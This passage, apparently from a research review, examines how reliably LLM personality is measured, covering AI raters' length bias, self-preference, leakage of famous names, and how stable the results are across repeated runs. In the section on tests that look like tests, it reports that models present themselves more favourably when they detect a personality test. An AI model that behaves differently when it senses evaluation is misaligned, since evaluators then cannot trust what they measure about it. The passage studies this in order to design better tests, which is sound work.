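If models are this similar, they will be hard to rank with any measure. A correlation of .50 in a varied group would fall to about .23 in a group with 40% as much spread. This could explain some of the weak results from comparisons across models, but not all of them, because Contreras's human and AI raters still agreed fairly well about which models showed more of a characteristic.

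### When the scoring model shares the subject's habits

Scoring models also show bias when they rate people. In the Mainz study, the chatbot raters gave human authors higher scores for openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. This bias is harder to detect when the subject is also a model, because training may have given both models similar standards for a good answer.

Contreras, for example, defined verbosity by habits such as unrequested disclaimers and long preambles, but the word count of a model's responses correlated .44 with human ratings and .87 with language models' ratings. Word count therefore accounted for about 19% of the variance in the human ratings and 76% in the language models' ratings. A model that gives long but direct answers would get a high verbosity score from an AI rater.

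Self-reported responsiveness agreed much better with AI ratings than with human ratings. When Contreras held length, formatting and exclamation marks constant, the correlation between self-reports and AI ratings rose from .53 to .67, so these features can't explain this closer agreement. Perhaps models describe themselves as ideal assistants and also give high ratings to responses that fit that ideal. With 25 models, though, he couldn't rule out that self-reports, AI ratings and human ratings all measured the same thing with different amounts of error.

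Models may also favor their own output. Contreras guarded against this by never letting a model rate responses from its own developer's models. LMLPA has no such safeguard, since GPT-4-Turbo both answered the questions and rated the answers. Its high agreement with the three human raters supports its ratings of those 44 answers, but they all came from GPT-4-Turbo, so the comparison can't show whether it would rate a competitor's answers differently. This bias is less of a concern for InCharacter, whose GPT-3.5 agents matched their characters on 73.9% of Big Five traits when Gemini scored them, close to the 76.6% when GPT-4 did.

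Giving the scoring model a narrower task may help. Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* describes tests that turn questionnaire statements into realistic situations with two actions to choose between, one that fits the trait and one that goes against it. Three people check each situation. The model being tested responds freely, and another model decides which action the response supports. As a hypothetical example, a statement about speaking up could become a situation where a user asks whether to point out a manager's mistake in a meeting. The scorer then only has to decide whether the model advised speaking up, which is easier than rating its assertiveness from 1 to 5.

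*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, similarly used a language model to check for specific behaviors in 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The rating model's decisions matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, with a kappa of .67. The behaviors concern a model's effect on users, such as whether it supports their learning, so the result shows only that AI raters can do fairly well when the criterion is observable. Real users might also draw out different behavior than the simulated users did.

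### Famous names

A scoring model may already have information about a character's personality before it reads the interview. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate 226 public figures on a ten-item questionnaire. Its ratings correlated between .76 and .87 with the pooled ratings of 600 people. Their earlier study, *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (2024), predicted people's impressions using only the list of numbers by which GPT-3 represents each name. The correlations were .78 to .88 after correction for random error. They fell to between .53 and .70 when the analysis controlled for each person's likability and demographics, so general popularity explains part of the result.

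The same is probably true of fictional characters as famous as Harry Potter. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the characters' names before scoring. But an answer about art in Liyue still reveals that the character comes from *Genshin Impact*, and a scoring model that recognizes the setting could give Zhong Li the personality that fans expect. The scores would then agree more closely with the Personality Database without reflecting the agent's behavior. A stricter test would also replace places, friends and catchphrases.

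The agent itself may also rely on the name. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) found that models played characters less well when the characters' names were anonymized. Adding information about the character's personality improved the role-playing, whether it came from votes on a website or from the model's own answers to a questionnaire or interview. Results with famous characters may therefore be too optimistic for a company that has invented a persona for its support chatbot, because neither the chatbot nor the scoring model will have been trained on fan discussions of that persona.

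### Tests that look like tests

Language models tend to present themselves favorably on questionnaires. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that they do so when they seem to detect a personality test. The bias appeared in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2, and was stronger in larger and more recent models.

A model can still recognize a personality test when the questions are open. LMLPA's prompt begins "You are about to participate in a personality test," and InCharacter's questions are so close to the original items that a model could easily recognize them. Conversations with a real purpose, like those in the 500-chatbot study, are much harder to identify as tests because a request for help with a trip looks like any other. To measure how recognizing a test affects a model's answers, researchers could ask it the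 same questions with and without announcing the test, then compare both sets of answers with its behavior in ordinary tasks.

A drawback of realistic tasks is that the scores depend on the task. In Zou and colleagues' study, the chatbots' self-reported conscientiousness correlated .44 with users' ratings in public service and −.03 in social support. With 100 chatbots per task, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that too much attention to detail or rules may spoil a supportive conversation.

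The users' ratings suggest a simpler reason, which is that some tasks give a trait little chance to show. In social support, users gave chatbots set to be extremely conscientious an average conscientiousness rating of 3.93, and those set to be extremely careless 3.97, which is almost no difference. In travel planning, the averages were 4.60 and 3.20. A careless chatbot can leave the hotel out of a travel plan, but its carelessness hardly shows when a user wants to talk about a failed exam. Trait activation theory predicts the same for people. A developer should therefore test a chatbot on the tasks it will do, and expect to learn little about traits that those tasks don't bring out.

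### Repeating the interview

Limited evidence suggests that these assessments give repeatable results. Wang and colleagues ran the InCharacter procedure three times, collecting and scoring new answers each time. With expert rating by GPT-4, an agent's Big Five scores had a standard deviation across runs of 3.6% of the scale's range, or about 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Self-report scores varied less, by about 0.06 points, but matched the characters less well. The Mainz researchers found that models described themselves fairly consistently over ten rounds of questions.

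Both studies used the same questions every time. A real conversation also depends on the other person, and none of these studies compared a chatbot's scores when different people interviewed it. The study with 500 chatbots could have done so with the same number of participants by having 50 chatbots each talk to ten people, two for each task. Comparing a chatbot's scores from two people doing the same task would show how much the partner matters, and comparing its scores across tasks would show how far its personality carries over from planning a holiday to conducting a job interview.
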